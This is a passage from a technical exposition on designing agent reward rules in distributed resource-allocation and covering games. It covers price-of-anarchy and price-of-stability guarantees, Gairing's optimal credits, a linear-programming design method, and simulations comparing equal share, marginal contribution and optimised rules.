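For example, halving every credit under equal share does not change the equilibria. But it halves every Dᵢ, so a (1, 1)-smooth game becomes (1/2, 1/2)-smooth, and the guarantee drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

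Paccagnan and colleagues prove a more damaging result for anonymous welfare functions. If one rule always gives each agent at least as much as another rule does, then any λ and μ that work for the second rule also work for the first. Raising credits towards the ceiling therefore never worsens the smoothness bound, so equal share, which hands out exactly the welfare, always has the best bound. In covering problems, that bound is 1/2.

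They then compare equal share with a rule that gives a lone user the site's full value, two users 0.418 of it each and three users 0.254 each. The rule therefore distributes 84% of the value between two users and 76% among three. Its true price of anarchy is 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632, but smoothness cannot prove a bound above 1/2 for it. A designer who ranked rules by their smoothness bounds would choose equal share and give up 13 percentage points of guaranteed welfare.

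The remedy is to keep the agents' actual credits in the inequality and compare them with what each agent would earn by switching. Rescaling the credits then multiplies both sides by the same factor. Paccagnan and colleagues' linear program for the exact price of anarchy works this way.

Smoothness works better where the payoffs are given and add up to the objective. In a traffic game where each driver minimizes their own delay and the objective is to minimize total delay, Roughgarden proves that smoothness gives the exact worst-case ratio of total delay at equilibrium to the minimum possible. When delays grow linearly with the number of cars, this ratio is 2.5.

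### One half against a central planner

In covering problems, an efficient central algorithm with access to every agent's options can also guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, of the best welfare. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A guarantee of 1/2 is therefore about 0.13 below what a central planner could guarantee in reasonable time.

Some central methods do no better than the agents. The simplest, the greedy algorithm, assigns agents one at a time to whichever option adds the most welfare. When agents have different options, it guarantees only half the optimal welfare. In the three-site game, it might send agent 1 to B, since A and B are worth the same, and then agent 2 could add nothing.

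The comparison slightly favours the agents, because the greedy algorithm always finishes, whereas the price of anarchy assumes that the agents have already reached an equilibrium. Paccagnan and colleagues note that finding one can be computationally hard in games of this kind. However, the gap between 0.5 and 0.632 comes from the standard rules rather than from decentralisation itself, since Paccagnan and colleagues' alternative rule reaches 1 − 1/e with credits that depend only on the number of users at each site.

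### Limits of a worst-case ratio

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, measure how firmly agents hold to an equilibrium by its stability margin, which is the sum of the extra costs they would bear if each switched alone to its action in the best arrangement, divided by the total cost at equilibrium. In any congestion game that attains the worst-case ratio, the margin is zero, so every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the best arrangement. The same is true of resource allocation games in which agents maximise payoffs.

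Vetta's argument gives a better guarantee when the margin is larger. If the agents would together lose S × W(a) in credit by switching, the chain of inequalities becomes W(a) ≥ W(b) − W(a) + S × W(a), so the equilibrium has at least 1/(2 − S) of the best welfare, or two thirds when S = 0.5.

Fragility is not very reassuring, though, because a small margin improves the guarantee only slightly. In the version of the three-site game without ties, where B is worth 1.01 and C is worth 0.01, the margin is about 0.02, so small errors in the values would not make the agents move. The welfare is still only 0.507 of the best possible.

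Randomness in agents' choices can help them leave a bad equilibrium. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (Seaton and Brown, 2021) simulates a covering game in which all but one of the agents cannot see the others and act as if they were alone. When agents nearly always took their best option, welfare averaged 9% of the best possible. With moderate randomness it rose to 46%, and with more it fell again as agents chose worthless options. Because the researchers built the game to have a very bad equilibrium, the simulation gives little evidence of how common such equilibria are.

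How crowded the system is also matters. For road networks in which delay grows linearly with traffic, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) proves that the ratio for any given network approaches 1 when traffic is very light or very heavy. Covering problems under equal share behave similarly if every agent can reach every site. With n agents and m sites, an equilibrium with welfare W leaves at most m − 1 sites uncovered, each worth at most W/n, so the ratio is at least n/(n + m − 1). With 100 agents and ten sites, that is 0.917. The guarantee is near 1/2 only when there are at least about as many worthwhile sites as agents. If the designer knows that the system will be crowded, the general price of anarchy is far too pessimistic.

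The ratio also depends on what the designer counts as welfare. If an equilibrium produces 1 out of a possible 2, and a fixed camera elsewhere always contributes 98, then including the camera raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.99, even though the agents behave no better. When comparing two rules, the designer should at least leave out welfare that neither rule can affect.

When the agents are people, the ratio also depends on the units of each person's payoffs. To avoid this, Shilov and colleagues propose an invariant price of anarchy, which replaces the sum of payoffs with Nash welfare. Nash welfare is the product of the players' payoffs, each raised to a power that reflects the player's weight. They measure each player's payoff from a baseline in which the player gets nothing. Tripling one player's payoffs multiplies the Nash welfare of the best outcome and of the equilibrium by the same factor,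 so the ratio stays at 9/4 in their two-player example.

Replacing the sums in the smoothness inequality with products gives bounds on Nash welfare that also cover coarse correlated equilibria. If each player chooses one resource, and the payoff there falls no faster than 1/loadᵖ, the best outcome has at most 2ᵖ times the Nash welfare of any equilibrium. Equal share in a covering problem has p = 1, since each user's credit is the site's value divided by the number of users. Every equilibrium therefore has at least half the best possible Nash welfare. Vetta's guarantee is also one half, but for a different objective.

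Nash welfare measures how well off the agents are, so it suits a planner sharing money or road space among people. It suits sensor problems less well, because the designer cares about the events detected rather than the sensors' payoffs. It also requires every payoff to be positive, which rules out marginal contribution in covering problems, where any redundant agent earns nothing.

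## Optimising the rule

A designer can close the gap between the standard rules and the best central algorithms by solving for the credits that give the best guarantee.

When welfare depends only on the number of users, a rule can be a list of numbers: f(1) for a single user, f(2) for each of two users, and so on, each multiplied by the resource's value. Paccagnan and colleagues note that letting the credit also depend on which agent is present would not improve the guarantee. Every such list ensures that an equilibrium exists, because the game has a Rosenthal potential, which is a running sum of the credits.

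### Covering problems

Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, found the best list for covering problems. Gairing considers rules that pay a lone user the site's full value, never pay each member of a larger group more, and never hand out more than the site is worth. For such a rule, let χ (chi) be the smallest number that satisfies

j·f(j) − f(j+1) ≤ χ, for every j

The first term is the total the rule gives to the j users at a site, and f(j+1) is what one more user would receive there. Gairing proves that every equilibrium has at least 1/(1 + χ) of the best possible welfare.

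At an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone to its action in the best arrangement. The agents' credits at equilibrium therefore add up to at least the total they would get from these separate switches. The table shows both amounts for a site worth 1 with j users at equilibrium.

| Which arrangement covers the site | Credits held | Credits available by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Both | j·f(j) | At least f(j+1) |
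| Only the equilibrium | j·f(j), which is at most 1 | At least 0 |
| Only the best arrangement | 0 | At least 1 |

The last row gives the value of the sites that only the best arrangement covers. This value is at most χ times the value of the sites that both arrangements cover, plus the value of the sites that only the equilibrium covers. The best welfare is the value in the last row plus the value of the sites that both cover, so it is at most 1 + χ times the welfare at equilibrium.

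Both standard rules have χ close to 1. Under marginal contribution, f(1) = 1 and f(j) = 0 for every larger j, so j·f(j) − f(j+1) is 1 at a site with one user. Under equal share, the same difference is 1 − 1/(j+1), which is 1/2 at a site with one user and approaches 1 as the number of users grows.

Suppose at most k agents can reach any one site. If all k are already there, no newcomer can arrive, and an agent that would use the site in the best arrangement simply keeps f(k). The condition for a full site is therefore (k − 1)·f(k) ≤ χ. With k = 2, the designer has to satisfy

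1 − f(2) ≤ χ
f(2) ≤ χ

Raising f(2) relaxes one condition and tightens the other, so the best choice makes them equal. That gives f(2) = 1/2, χ = 1/2 and a guarantee of 2/3, which is what equal share achieves. With k = 3, the conditions are

1 − f(2) ≤ χ
2f(2) − f(3) ≤ χ
2f(3) ≤ χ

If all three conditions hold with equality, then f(2) = 1 − χ and f(3) = χ/2, and the middle condition becomes 2 − 2χ − χ/2 = χ. So χ = 4/7, the credits are 1, 3/7 and 2/7, and the guarantee is 7/11, or about 0.636. A smaller χ would force f(2) above 3/7 and f(3) below 2/7, which would violate the middle condition. Equal share guarantees only 3/5 here.

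| Most agents that can reach a site | Best credits | Best guarantee | Equal share's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 1, 0.429, 0.286 | 0.636 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 1, 0.419, 0.258, 0.194 | 0.633 | 0.571 |
| 5 | 1, 0.418, 0.255, 0.182, 0.145 | 0.632 | 0.556 |
| No limit | 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180, 0.139, … | 0.632 | 0.500 |

The best credits hardly change after four agents, so a designer who does not know the size of the team loses almost nothing by using the last row. Gairing gives its formula, in which e ≈ 2.718:

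f(j) = (j − 1)! × [e − (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(j−1)!)] / (e − 1)

This limit rule has χ = 1/(e − 1) ≈ 0.582, so it guarantees 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632. Its credits also satisfy f(j+1) = j·f(j) − χ. That looks like an easy way to compute them, but each step multiplies any rounding error by j. The equivalent series

f(j) = [1/j + 1/(j(j+1)) + 1/(j(j+1)(j+2)) + …] / (e − 1)

avoids the problem. The series also shows how the rule treats large crowds: j·f(j) falls towards 0.582, so a big group shares only about 58% of the site's value.

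### A game that defeats every list of credits

Gairing also proves that no list of credits can guarantee more, using a game that has a bad equilibrium whatever the credits are. The sites form a tree and are all worth 1. Each branch represents an agent that chooses between the two sites at its ends, and one extra agent can use only the top site. For k = 3, the tree has 11 sites and there are 11 agents. Suppose each agent with two sites chooses the upper one.

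| Level | Sites | Users at each site | Credit of each user | Credit after moving down a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 | f(3) | f(3) |
| Second | 2 | 2 | f(2) | f(2) |
| Third | 4 | 1 | f(1) | f(1) |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | | |

An agent at the top site shares it with two others. If it moved down, it would join two agents there and again be one of three. The same tie occurs at every level, so no agent gains by moving, and the four bottom sites stay unwatched. If every agent chose its lower site, they would cover all 11 sites. The equilibrium covers seven, and 7/11 is exactly the guarantee of the best rule for k = 3. Better tie-breaking would not help, because making each site slightly more valuable than the ones below it would turn the ties into strict preferences wherever the credits are positive.

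As k grows, the numbers of sites on the levels, counted from the bottom, approach the proportions 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on. These add up to e, so the unwatched bottom level approaches 1/e of all the sites, and the equilibrium covers the remaining 1 − 1/e.

### A linear program for any welfare function

Gairing's argument requires a resource to be worth the same however many agents use it. Paccagnan and colleagues solve the design problem for any welfare function that depends on the number of users. They write the welfare of a resource with j users as v·w(j), where v is the resource's value and w is scaled so that w(1) = 1. Each user's credit is v·f(j).

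The price of anarchy is a minimum over infinitely many games. Four steps reduce it to a finite calculation:

1. Delete every action except the one each agent takes in the worst equilibrium and the one it takes in the best arrangement. Both arrangements are still possible, and the ratio of their welfare is unchanged.
2. Rescale the resources' values so that the welfare at equilibrium is 1.
3. Give each resource a label (a, x, b), where a agents use it only at equilibrium, b agents use it only in the best arrangement, and x agents use it in both. (The letters a and b now stand for these counts and not for joint choices.) Only the total value of the resources with each label matters.
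4. Replace the agents' separate equilibrium conditions with their sum.

A resource with label (a, x, b) has a + x users at equilibrium and b + x in the best arrangement. If each agent considers switching alone to its choice in the best arrangement, a agents would each give up f(a+x) on this resource, b agents would each gain f(a+x+1), and the x agents who use it in both arrangements would see no change. At an equilibrium no agent gains by switching alone, so the sum of a·f(a+x) − b·f(a+x+1) over all resources, weighted by their values, is at least 0.

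The best rule for up to n agents then solves a linear program. The designer chooses f(1), …, f(n) and a number μ, with f(1) ≥ 1, to make μ as small as possible while satisfying

w(b+x) + a·f(a+x) − b·f(a+x+1) ≤ μ·w(a+x)

for every label with a + x + b between 1 and n. Terms with no meaning, such as w(0) and f(n+1), count as 0. The guarantee is 1/μ.

The guarantee can be checked by multiplying each condition by the value of its resource and adding up the results. The left side becomes the best welfare plus what the agents would lose by switching, and the right side becomes μ times the equilibrium welfare. The agents' loss is not negative, so the best welfare is at most μ times the equilibrium welfare. Unlike a smoothness proof, this proof keeps the agents' actual credits.

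The guarantee is also exact, even though the sum in step 4 can be positive when one agent would like to move. Paccagnan and colleagues show this by building a symmetrical game. They split the value of each label equally among n resources arranged in a circle, and each agent uses the same pattern of resources, shifted one place round from the previous agent's. All agents are then in the same position, so if their individual gains from moving add up to zero or less, none of them would gain by moving.

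With 100 agents there are 176,850 labels, but Paccagnan and colleagues prove that only those with a, x or b equal to 0, or with a + x + b = n, can affect the solution. The program therefore has only 2n² + 1 conditions, or 20,001 for 100 agents, in n + 1 unknowns, whereas earlier programs of this kind grew exponentially with the number of agents and actions. If several welfare functions may occur, the designer solves one program for each, and the lowest of the resulting guarantees applies to the whole system.

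### The program for two agents

For a covering problem with two agents, w(1) = w(2) = 1, and there are nine labels.

| Label (a, x, b) | Condition |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | f(1) ≤ μ |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2f(2) ≤ μ |
| (0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0) | 1 ≤ μ |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 ≤ f(1) |
| (0, 0, 2) | 1 ≤ 2f(1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 + f(2) ≤ μ |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 + f(1) − f(2) ≤ μ |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 − f(2) ≤ μ |

A larger f(1) only makes the conditions harder to meet, so the best choice is f(1) = 1. The conditions that limit μ are then 1 + f(2) ≤ μ and 2 − f(2) ≤ μ. The smallest μ that satisfies both is 3/2, at f(2) = 1/2, which again gives a guarantee of 2/3.

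In the second part of their work, Paccagnan and colleagues use the program to confirm that Gairing's bound is exact for covering problems. They also drop Gairing's requirements that credits never rise with the number of users and never add up to more than the site's value. Gairing's rule was still the best in their numerical tests.

### Why it helps to misreport welfare

The two limiting conditions correspond to two ways in which agents can get stuck.

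The label (1, 1, 0) describes crowding. Both agents choose the same site at equilibrium, but one of them should be elsewhere. This happens under equal share in the two-site game when B is worth 0.5. A smaller f(2) would make them spread out.

The label (1, 0, 1) describes blocking, where one agent is at a site that another should be using. Suppose two agents each watch a different site worth 0.5. In the best arrangement they swap sites, which lets each also watch an extra site. Under marginal contribution, an agent that switches alone loses 0.5 and earns only the value of its extra site, because the other agent still occupies the site it moves to. If the extra sites are worth 0.5 each, neither agent gains by switching alone, and the equilibrium has half the best welfare. With f(2) = 1/2, a switching agent also earns 0.25 at the occupied site, so both agents stay where they are only if the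 extra sites are worth 0.25 or less. The equilibrium then has at least two thirds of the best welfare.

Rewarding a redundant visit, which marginal contribution does not do, can push another agent somewhere useful, but too large a reward attracts crowds. The limit rule gives each of two users 0.418, which is enough to remove the bad equilibrium of the three-site game. In the two-site game, it gets the agents to spread out whenever B is worth more than 0.418, while equal share does so only when B is worth more than 0.5. The limit rule can still prevent the best arrangement from being an equilibrium, as it does when B is worth 0.4.

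The credits that give the best guarantee can add up to more than the welfare. Suppose two vehicles each destroy a target with probability 0.5, so that w(1) = 1 and w(2) = 1.5 after scaling. The limiting conditions are 2 − f(2) ≤ μ and 1 + f(2) ≤ 1.5μ, which give f(2) = 0.8 and μ = 1.2. The two vehicles together receive 1.6, while the welfare is 1.5. This rule guarantees 0.833 of the best welfare, compared with 0.8 for equal share and 0.667 for marginal contribution.

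### Diminishing returns

When w never falls and has diminishing returns, Paccagnan and colleagues turn the program into explicit formulas. The guarantee of marginal contribution is 1/(1 + m), where m is the largest value, over j from 1 to n, of

min(j, n − j) × [2w(j) − w(j−1) − w(j+1)] / w(j)

For identical vehicles with success probability p, the maximum occurs at j = 1 and equals p, so marginal contribution guarantees 1/(1 + p) for any number of vehicles, whereas equal share's guarantee falls as the team grows. With ten vehicles, equal share is slightly better at p = 0.8 (0.568 against 0.556), but marginal contribution is better at p = 0.5 (0.667 against 0.635). With 100 vehicles and p = 0.1, marginal contribution guarantees 0.91, while equal share guarantees no more than 0.59. The Shapley value therefore does not always have the better guarantee, which answers the question that Marden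 and Roughgarden left open.

A designer may know only roughly how fast returns diminish. Curvature measures this by comparing what the last agent adds with what the first adds:

c = 1 − [w(n) − w(n−1)] / w(1)

If every agent adds as much as the first, c is 0. If the last agent adds nothing, as in a covering problem, c is 1. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, prove that for the class of all welfare functions with diminishing returns and curvature at most c, the best guarantee is

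1 − c/e

Even a designer who knows nothing about c can therefore guarantee 1 − 1/e. The proof also gives a rule, which can be illustrated with three vehicles and p = 0.5. In this example, w is 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for one, two and three vehicles. The third vehicle adds 0.25, so c = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

The first step of the proof is to write w as a mixture of simple functions Vₖ, in which each of the first k users adds 1 and each later user adds 1 − c. With c = 0.75, the values for one, two and three users are 1, 1.25 and 1.5 under V₁, and 1, 2 and 2.25 under V₂. Two thirds of V₁ plus one third of V₂ gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which is w. Chandan and colleagues give a formula for the weights and show that they are never negative.

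Next, each Vₖ has its own best rule, with a guarantee of

1 − c × kᵏe⁻ᵏ / k!

For c = 0.75 this is 0.724 for V₁ and 0.797 for V₂. The credits come from a recursion that starts at f(1) = 1:

f(j+1) = the larger of 1 − c and 1 + [j·f(j) − Vₖ(j)/g] / k, where g is the guarantee for Vₖ

The credits are 1, 0.619 and 0.512 for V₁, and 1, 0.873 and 0.618 for V₂.

Finally, the designer mixes the rules in the same proportions as the functions, which gives credits of 1, 0.704 and 0.547. The conditions of the linear program are linear in w and f, so if each part satisfies them, the mixture does too, with the larger of the two values of μ. The mixture therefore guarantees at least 0.724, the lower of the two guarantees. No rule can guarantee more for the whole class, because the class includes V₁, for which 0.724 is the best possible guarantee.

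For a given welfare function, the mixture's guarantee is usually better than 1 − c/e. In the three-vehicle example, its exact guarantee, computed by the linear program, is 0.771, while the best rule, with credits of 1, 0.743 and 0.6, guarantees 0.795. Chandan and colleagues found that the mixture designed for c = 1 comes close to the best possible guarantee in vehicle-target problems at every success probability. The mixture is also more practical when there are too many welfare functions, or too many agents, to solve a linear program for each case.

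### Comparison with the best central algorithms

The match between the best rule and the best efficient central algorithm in covering problems extends to other welfare functions with diminishing returns.

*Tight Approximation Guarantees for Concave Coverage Problems* (2020) gives a centralised algorithm whose guarantee is the Poisson concavity ratio. This ratio is the lowest value, over all x, of the expected welfare when the number of agents using a resource follows a Poisson distribution with mean x, divided by w(x), the welfare when exactly x agents use it. In a covering problem the lowest value occurs at x = 1. *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026) shows that the ratio is then the probability that at least one agent uses the resource, which is 1 − 1/e.

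For identical vehicles, the lowest value is also at x = 1 and equals (1 − e⁻ᵖ)/p. With p = 0.8 this is 0.688, the same to three decimals as the linear program's guarantee for ten vehicles. The lowest value and the linear program's guarantee both equal 1 − kᵏe⁻ᵏ/k! when a site gains value from each of its first k watchers and nothing from later ones. This is 0.729 for k = 2 and 0.776 for k = 3, whereas the simple greedy algorithm guarantees 0.632.

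Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can beat the Poisson ratio by any fixed amount when welfare per user falls towards zero as users are added (cited in *On the Correlation Gap of Matroids*, 2022). In these problems, a central planner with limited computing time therefore has no better guarantee than well-designed local credits provide once the agents reach an equilibrium.

When each extra user keeps adding at least a fixed amount, as with V₁ when c is below 1, the 2020 paper's algorithm guarantees 1 − c/e, the same as the best rule. The paper leaves open whether a better efficient algorithm exists. Chandan and colleagues describe 1 − c/e as the best that efficient algorithms can achieve, but the hardness result they rely on covers a wider class of submodular functions, including many that are not sums over resources. For the same reason, a rule tailored to one welfare function can beat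 1 − c/e without contradicting that result. The rule for ten vehicles does so at p = 0.8, where 1 − c/e is 0.632.

### Increasing returns

Some tasks reward cooperation, so that each extra agent adds at least as much as the one before. Total welfare is then supermodular, the opposite of submodular. Paccagnan and colleagues show that the best possible guarantee is

n / w(n)

and that equal share achieves it. If n agents produce n², the guarantee is 1/n, or only 0.1 for ten agents. If they produce n^1.5, it is about 0.32 for ten.

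No list of credits can do better, because of the following game. Each agent can use either its own private resource or one common resource of the same type and value. An agent earns f(1) alone on its private resource, and would also earn f(1) if it were the first to move to the common one. No agent gains by moving first, whatever the credits for sharing, so everyone staying apart is an equilibrium. Its welfare is n, whereas all agents using the common resource would produce w(n).

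Any rule with f(1) = 1 also reaches the same guarantee if every other credit lies between 1 and w(j)/j. One such rule gives each user a credit of 1 regardless of who else is present, so the agents need no information about one another. Singh and Brown show that this kind of design remains optimal when agents can observe only some of the others. Marginal contribution gives more credit than w(j)/j and has a lower guarantee. If n agents produce n², it guarantees 1/(2n − 1), or about 0.053 for ten agents, roughly half of what equal share guarantees.

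### Simulations

A rule with the best worst-case performance might do badly in ordinary cases. Paccagnan and colleagues tested this on 100,000 random vehicle-target problems, each with ten vehicles, 11 targets and a success probability of 0.8. Each vehicle could attack one of two randomly chosen targets, and each target's value was a random number between 0 and 1. The problems were small enough to find the worst equilibrium and the best arrangement in each by exhaustive search.

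| Rule | Guarantee | Lowest ratio in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Best rule from the linear program | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The best rule also did better than both standard rules in less extreme cases. For any ratio up to 0.95, it left a smaller fraction of problems at or below that ratio. All three rules stayed well above their guarantees, partly because vehicles that each choose between two single targets cannot create every kind of worst case.

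Paccagnan and colleagues ran a larger test, which stored popular files, such as films, in 100 local stations of a mobile network. They scattered the stations and 1,000 files at random over a grid of 800 by 800 cells. People requested each file within 200 cells of its location, and each station could store up to five of the files requested at its own location. People requested the file ranked r at a rate of 1/r^α, with α between 0.6 and 0.9. A request counted as served once some station stored the file, which makes this a covering problem.

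In 100,000 random networks for each setting, stations served more requests under Gairing's rule than under equal share, both on average and in the worst network. The worst results were at least 10% better than the guarantees. With α = 0.7, stations that took turns choosing their best options reached an equilibrium in at most 11 rounds, with an average of 5.4 under Gairing's rule and 5.6 under equal share.

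The researchers could not compute the best arrangement for networks of this size, so they divided the welfare each rule achieved by the total rate of requests for all files. This understates how well both rules did, because the stations can hold at most 500 different files, and for α = 0.7 even the 500 most popular account for only about 79% of requests.

Chandan and colleagues ran a similar vehicle-target test, with 1,000 random problems at each of three success probabilities, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. They looked at the equilibrium the vehicles reached by taking turns, instead of searching for the worst one. They compared equal share, their mixture for c = 1, and a rule that gives every vehicle the total welfare and has the same equilibria as marginal contribution.

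At all three probabilities, the mixture had the highest minimum, as its guarantee would suggest, and giving every vehicle the total welfare had the lowest. But total welfare had the highest median and 25th percentile. Under all three rules, the vehicles reached the best arrangement in at least a quarter of the problems.

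## Choosing between the worst and the best equilibrium

In Chandan and colleagues' simulation, the rule with the best guarantee had the highest minimum, but vehicles that maximised total welfare had the highest median. Part of this conflict is unavoidable, because in covering problems any rule that guarantees more than half of the best welfare at every equilibrium also prevents the best arrangement from being an equilibrium in some games.

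The conflict comes from the credit for visiting a site that someone else already covers. Any positive credit for a second user removes the bad equilibrium of the three-site game. But if two users of a site worth 1 get 0.1 each, an agent alone at a site worth 0.09 will leave it unwatched to join the agent at the first site. The only rules that never draw agents away from the best arrangement are those that give redundant agents no credit.

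In *Distributed Welfare Games*, Marden and Wierman find that when welfare is submodular, the marginal contribution rule has a price of stability of 1 and a price of anarchy of 1/2. For budget-balanced rules, both values are 1/2.

### Why budget balance rules out the optimum

Marden and Wierman proved in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (2009) that no budget-balanced rule can always make the best arrangement an equilibrium. Their 2013 paper states the result for rules that are also local and scalable, and a game with two agents is enough to show it.

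When both agents choose a site A worth 1, a budget-balanced rule gives them credits that add up to 1, so at least one of them, the favoured agent, gets 0.5 or more. Because the rule is local, this credit doesn't depend on any other site. Because it is scalable, the designer fixed it before knowing the action sets. Suppose the favoured agent can choose either A or a site B worth 0.4, while the other agent can choose only A. The best arrangement puts the favoured agent at B, for a total welfare of 1.4. But that agent earns 0.4 at B and would earn at least 0.5 at A, so it moves to A. A rule that favours the other agent fails in the same game with the roles swapped.

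The loss grows with the number of agents, n. Suppose an agent's credit at A never rises when others join, and let cᵢ be agent i's credit when all n are there. Give each agent with a positive credit its own site worth slightly less than cᵢ. Each of them prefers A whoever else is there, so the only equilibrium has a welfare of 1. The best arrangement leaves only the agent with the smallest credit at A and has a welfare of almost 2 minus that credit. The smallest credit is at most 1/n, so the ratio of equilibrium welfare to the best welfare is at most about n/(2n − 1), which equal share guarantees in covering problems. A rule that ranks the agents and gives all the credit to the first does worse, falling to 1/2 with only two agents.

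Marginal contribution avoids the problem by handing out less than the welfare.

### How good the best equilibrium is

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, work out the price of stability for covering problems in which each agent chooses one site. They consider lists of credits f(1), f(2) and so on that start at 1 and never rise. Let γ be the largest value of (j − 1)·f(j) over all numbers of users j. Then

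price of stability = 1 / (1 + γ)

The worst game is like the one above. All j agents can choose a site worth 1, and each also has its own site worth slightly less than f(j), so everyone chooses the shared site, for a welfare of 1. Sending all but one of them to their own sites would add almost (j − 1)·f(j).

To show that no game is worse, Ramaswamy and colleagues start from the equilibrium with the highest potential and imagine a chain of moves. One agent moves to its site in the best arrangement, an agent already there moves to its own site in the best arrangement, and so on until someone reaches a site that no one had covered. The chain changes the potential by the value of this new site minus the credit the first agent gave up. Since the potential is already at its highest, the new site is worth no more than that credit.

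At a site with j users that both the equilibrium and the best arrangement cover, one user either belongs there in the best arrangement or makes way for the agent who does, so at most j − 1 users can start chains. The new sites these chains reach are together worth at most (j − 1)·f(j) times the value of the site where they start. At a site that only the equilibrium covers, all j users can start chains, but j·f(j) is at most 1 + γ. Adding these limits shows that the best welfare is at most 1 + γ times the equilibrium's.

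The argument holds only for an equilibrium with the highest potential, because an ordinary equilibrium guarantees only that no agent gains by moving alone. The bad equilibrium of the three-site game meets this condition, but the potential rises from 1 to 2 if agent 1 moves to A, making room for agent 2 to move to B.

Marginal contribution has γ = 0 and is the only list with a price of stability of 1. Under equal share, γ approaches 1 as groups grow, which gives a price of stability of 1/2. Under Gairing's rule, γ approaches 0.582, so the price of stability is 0.632, the same as the price of anarchy.

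### The frontier for covering problems

A designer can now ask for the best price of stability among all rules whose price of anarchy is at least α. From Gairing's conditions, such a rule must satisfy

f(j + 1) ≥ j·f(j) − χ, where χ = 1/α − 1

The price of stability is higher when the credits are smaller, so the best rule pays the least that these conditions allow. Starting from f(1) = 1, that is

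f(j) = (j − 1)! × [1 − χ × (1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(j−1)!)], or 0 if this is negative

The frontier is 1/(1 + γ) for these credits. If α is 1/2 or less, marginal contribution meets the requirement and the price of stability can be 1. If any number of agents can reach a site, the frontier has these points:

| Price of anarchy | Credits for 1, 2, 3, … users | Best price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1, 0, 0, … | 1.000 |
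| 0.550 | 1, 0.182, 0, … | 0.846 |
| 0.600 | 1, 0.333, 0, … | 0.750 |
| 0.625 | 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0, … | 0.714 |
| 0.630 | 1, 0.413, 0.238, 0.127, 0, … | 0.677 |
| 0.632 | Gairing's rule | 0.632 |

Up to a price of anarchy of 0.625, the second user's credit alone sets the frontier, which simplifies to α/(3α − 1). Beyond that point, larger groups matter, and the price of stability falls by 0.08 as the price of anarchy rises by the last 0.007. The rule in the fourth row is therefore a good compromise, and it is easy to program because it gives agents nothing once four share a site. Equal share is a poor choice by both measures, because marginal contribution has the same price of anarchy of 1/2 and twice the price of stability.

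### When to prefer each end

If the agents take turns making profitable moves, the designer can't control which equilibrium they reach, so the price of anarchy is the safer guide. Gairing's rule or the compromise rule suits this case. Marginal contribution is better if a learning method leads the agents to the arrangement with the highest potential, because under that rule the potential is total welfare. Under Gairing's rule, the equilibrium with the highest potential may have only 0.632 of the best welfare, so such a method doesn't improve the guarantee.

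The starting point matters too. Suppose a planner works out a good arrangement before the sensors go into the field. Under marginal contribution, every profitable move raises total welfare, so welfare never falls below its starting level. Under Gairing's rule, the sensors can leave the best arrangement, as they do in the two-site game when B is worth 0.4.

In some problems the designer gives up little or nothing by choosing marginal contribution. For vehicles with a success probability of 0.1, its guarantee is 0.91. Singh and Brown prove that marginal contribution has the best price of anarchy in covering problems on many information networks when agents can observe only some of the others.

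### Adding a state

The limits so far apply to rules that depend only on which agents are at a resource now. Marden and Wierman show that a budget-balanced rule can avoid these limits if credits also depend on a state, a variable that records information about earlier play.

Li and Marden, in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, give a general definition of equilibrium for games with a state. At each step, the agents' payoffs depend on their choices and the current state, and a fixed function computes the next state from the same two things. A joint choice and a state form an equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its choice, either now or in any later state that arises while everyone keeps the same choice, and if the current state eventually recurs.

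The order of arrival makes a simple state. Each site keeps a list of its users, newcomers join at the end, and each agent's credit is the welfare it adds to the agents ahead of it. Here is the two-site game, with A worth 1 and B worth 0.4:

| List at A | List at B | Credits of agents 1 and 2 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Empty | 1 and 0 | Agent 2 moves to B, where it earns 0.4 |
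| 1 | 2 | 1 and 0.4 | Nobody gains by moving |

In the second row, agent 2 would be last in line at A and earn nothing there. The credits at each site still add up to that site's welfare, yet the best arrangement is now an equilibrium. The impossibility proof does not apply here because it relies on a fixed split between the two agents at A, and here the split depends on who arrived first.

The same rule works for every submodular welfare function. An agent who moves earns exactly what it adds at the new resource and gives up at least as much as the old resource loses, so total welfare rises by at least as much as the agent gains. This means that no agent can gain by moving away from the best arrangement, and that agents eventually run out of moves that benefit them. The rule is also easier to compute than the Shapley value, since calculating each credit takes only two welfare values.

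Sharing welfare by order of arrival requires each resource or its users to keep an accurate list, and an agent must know who is ahead of it. This rule also doesn't improve the worst equilibrium. In the three-site game, agent 2 still earns nothing by joining agent 1 at B, so the price of anarchy stays at 1/2. The order of arrival therefore gives a budget-balanced rule the same two guarantees as marginal contribution, which is useful mainly when the credits are real money.

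*Budget-restricted utility games with ordered strategic decisions* (2014) considers games in which resources divide limited budgets among their users. It shows that these games may have no equilibrium, but that they always have one when the order of decisions affects the shares. In that case, the best equilibrium is optimal and the worst has at least half the optimal welfare. From some starting points, though, the players can take exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium.

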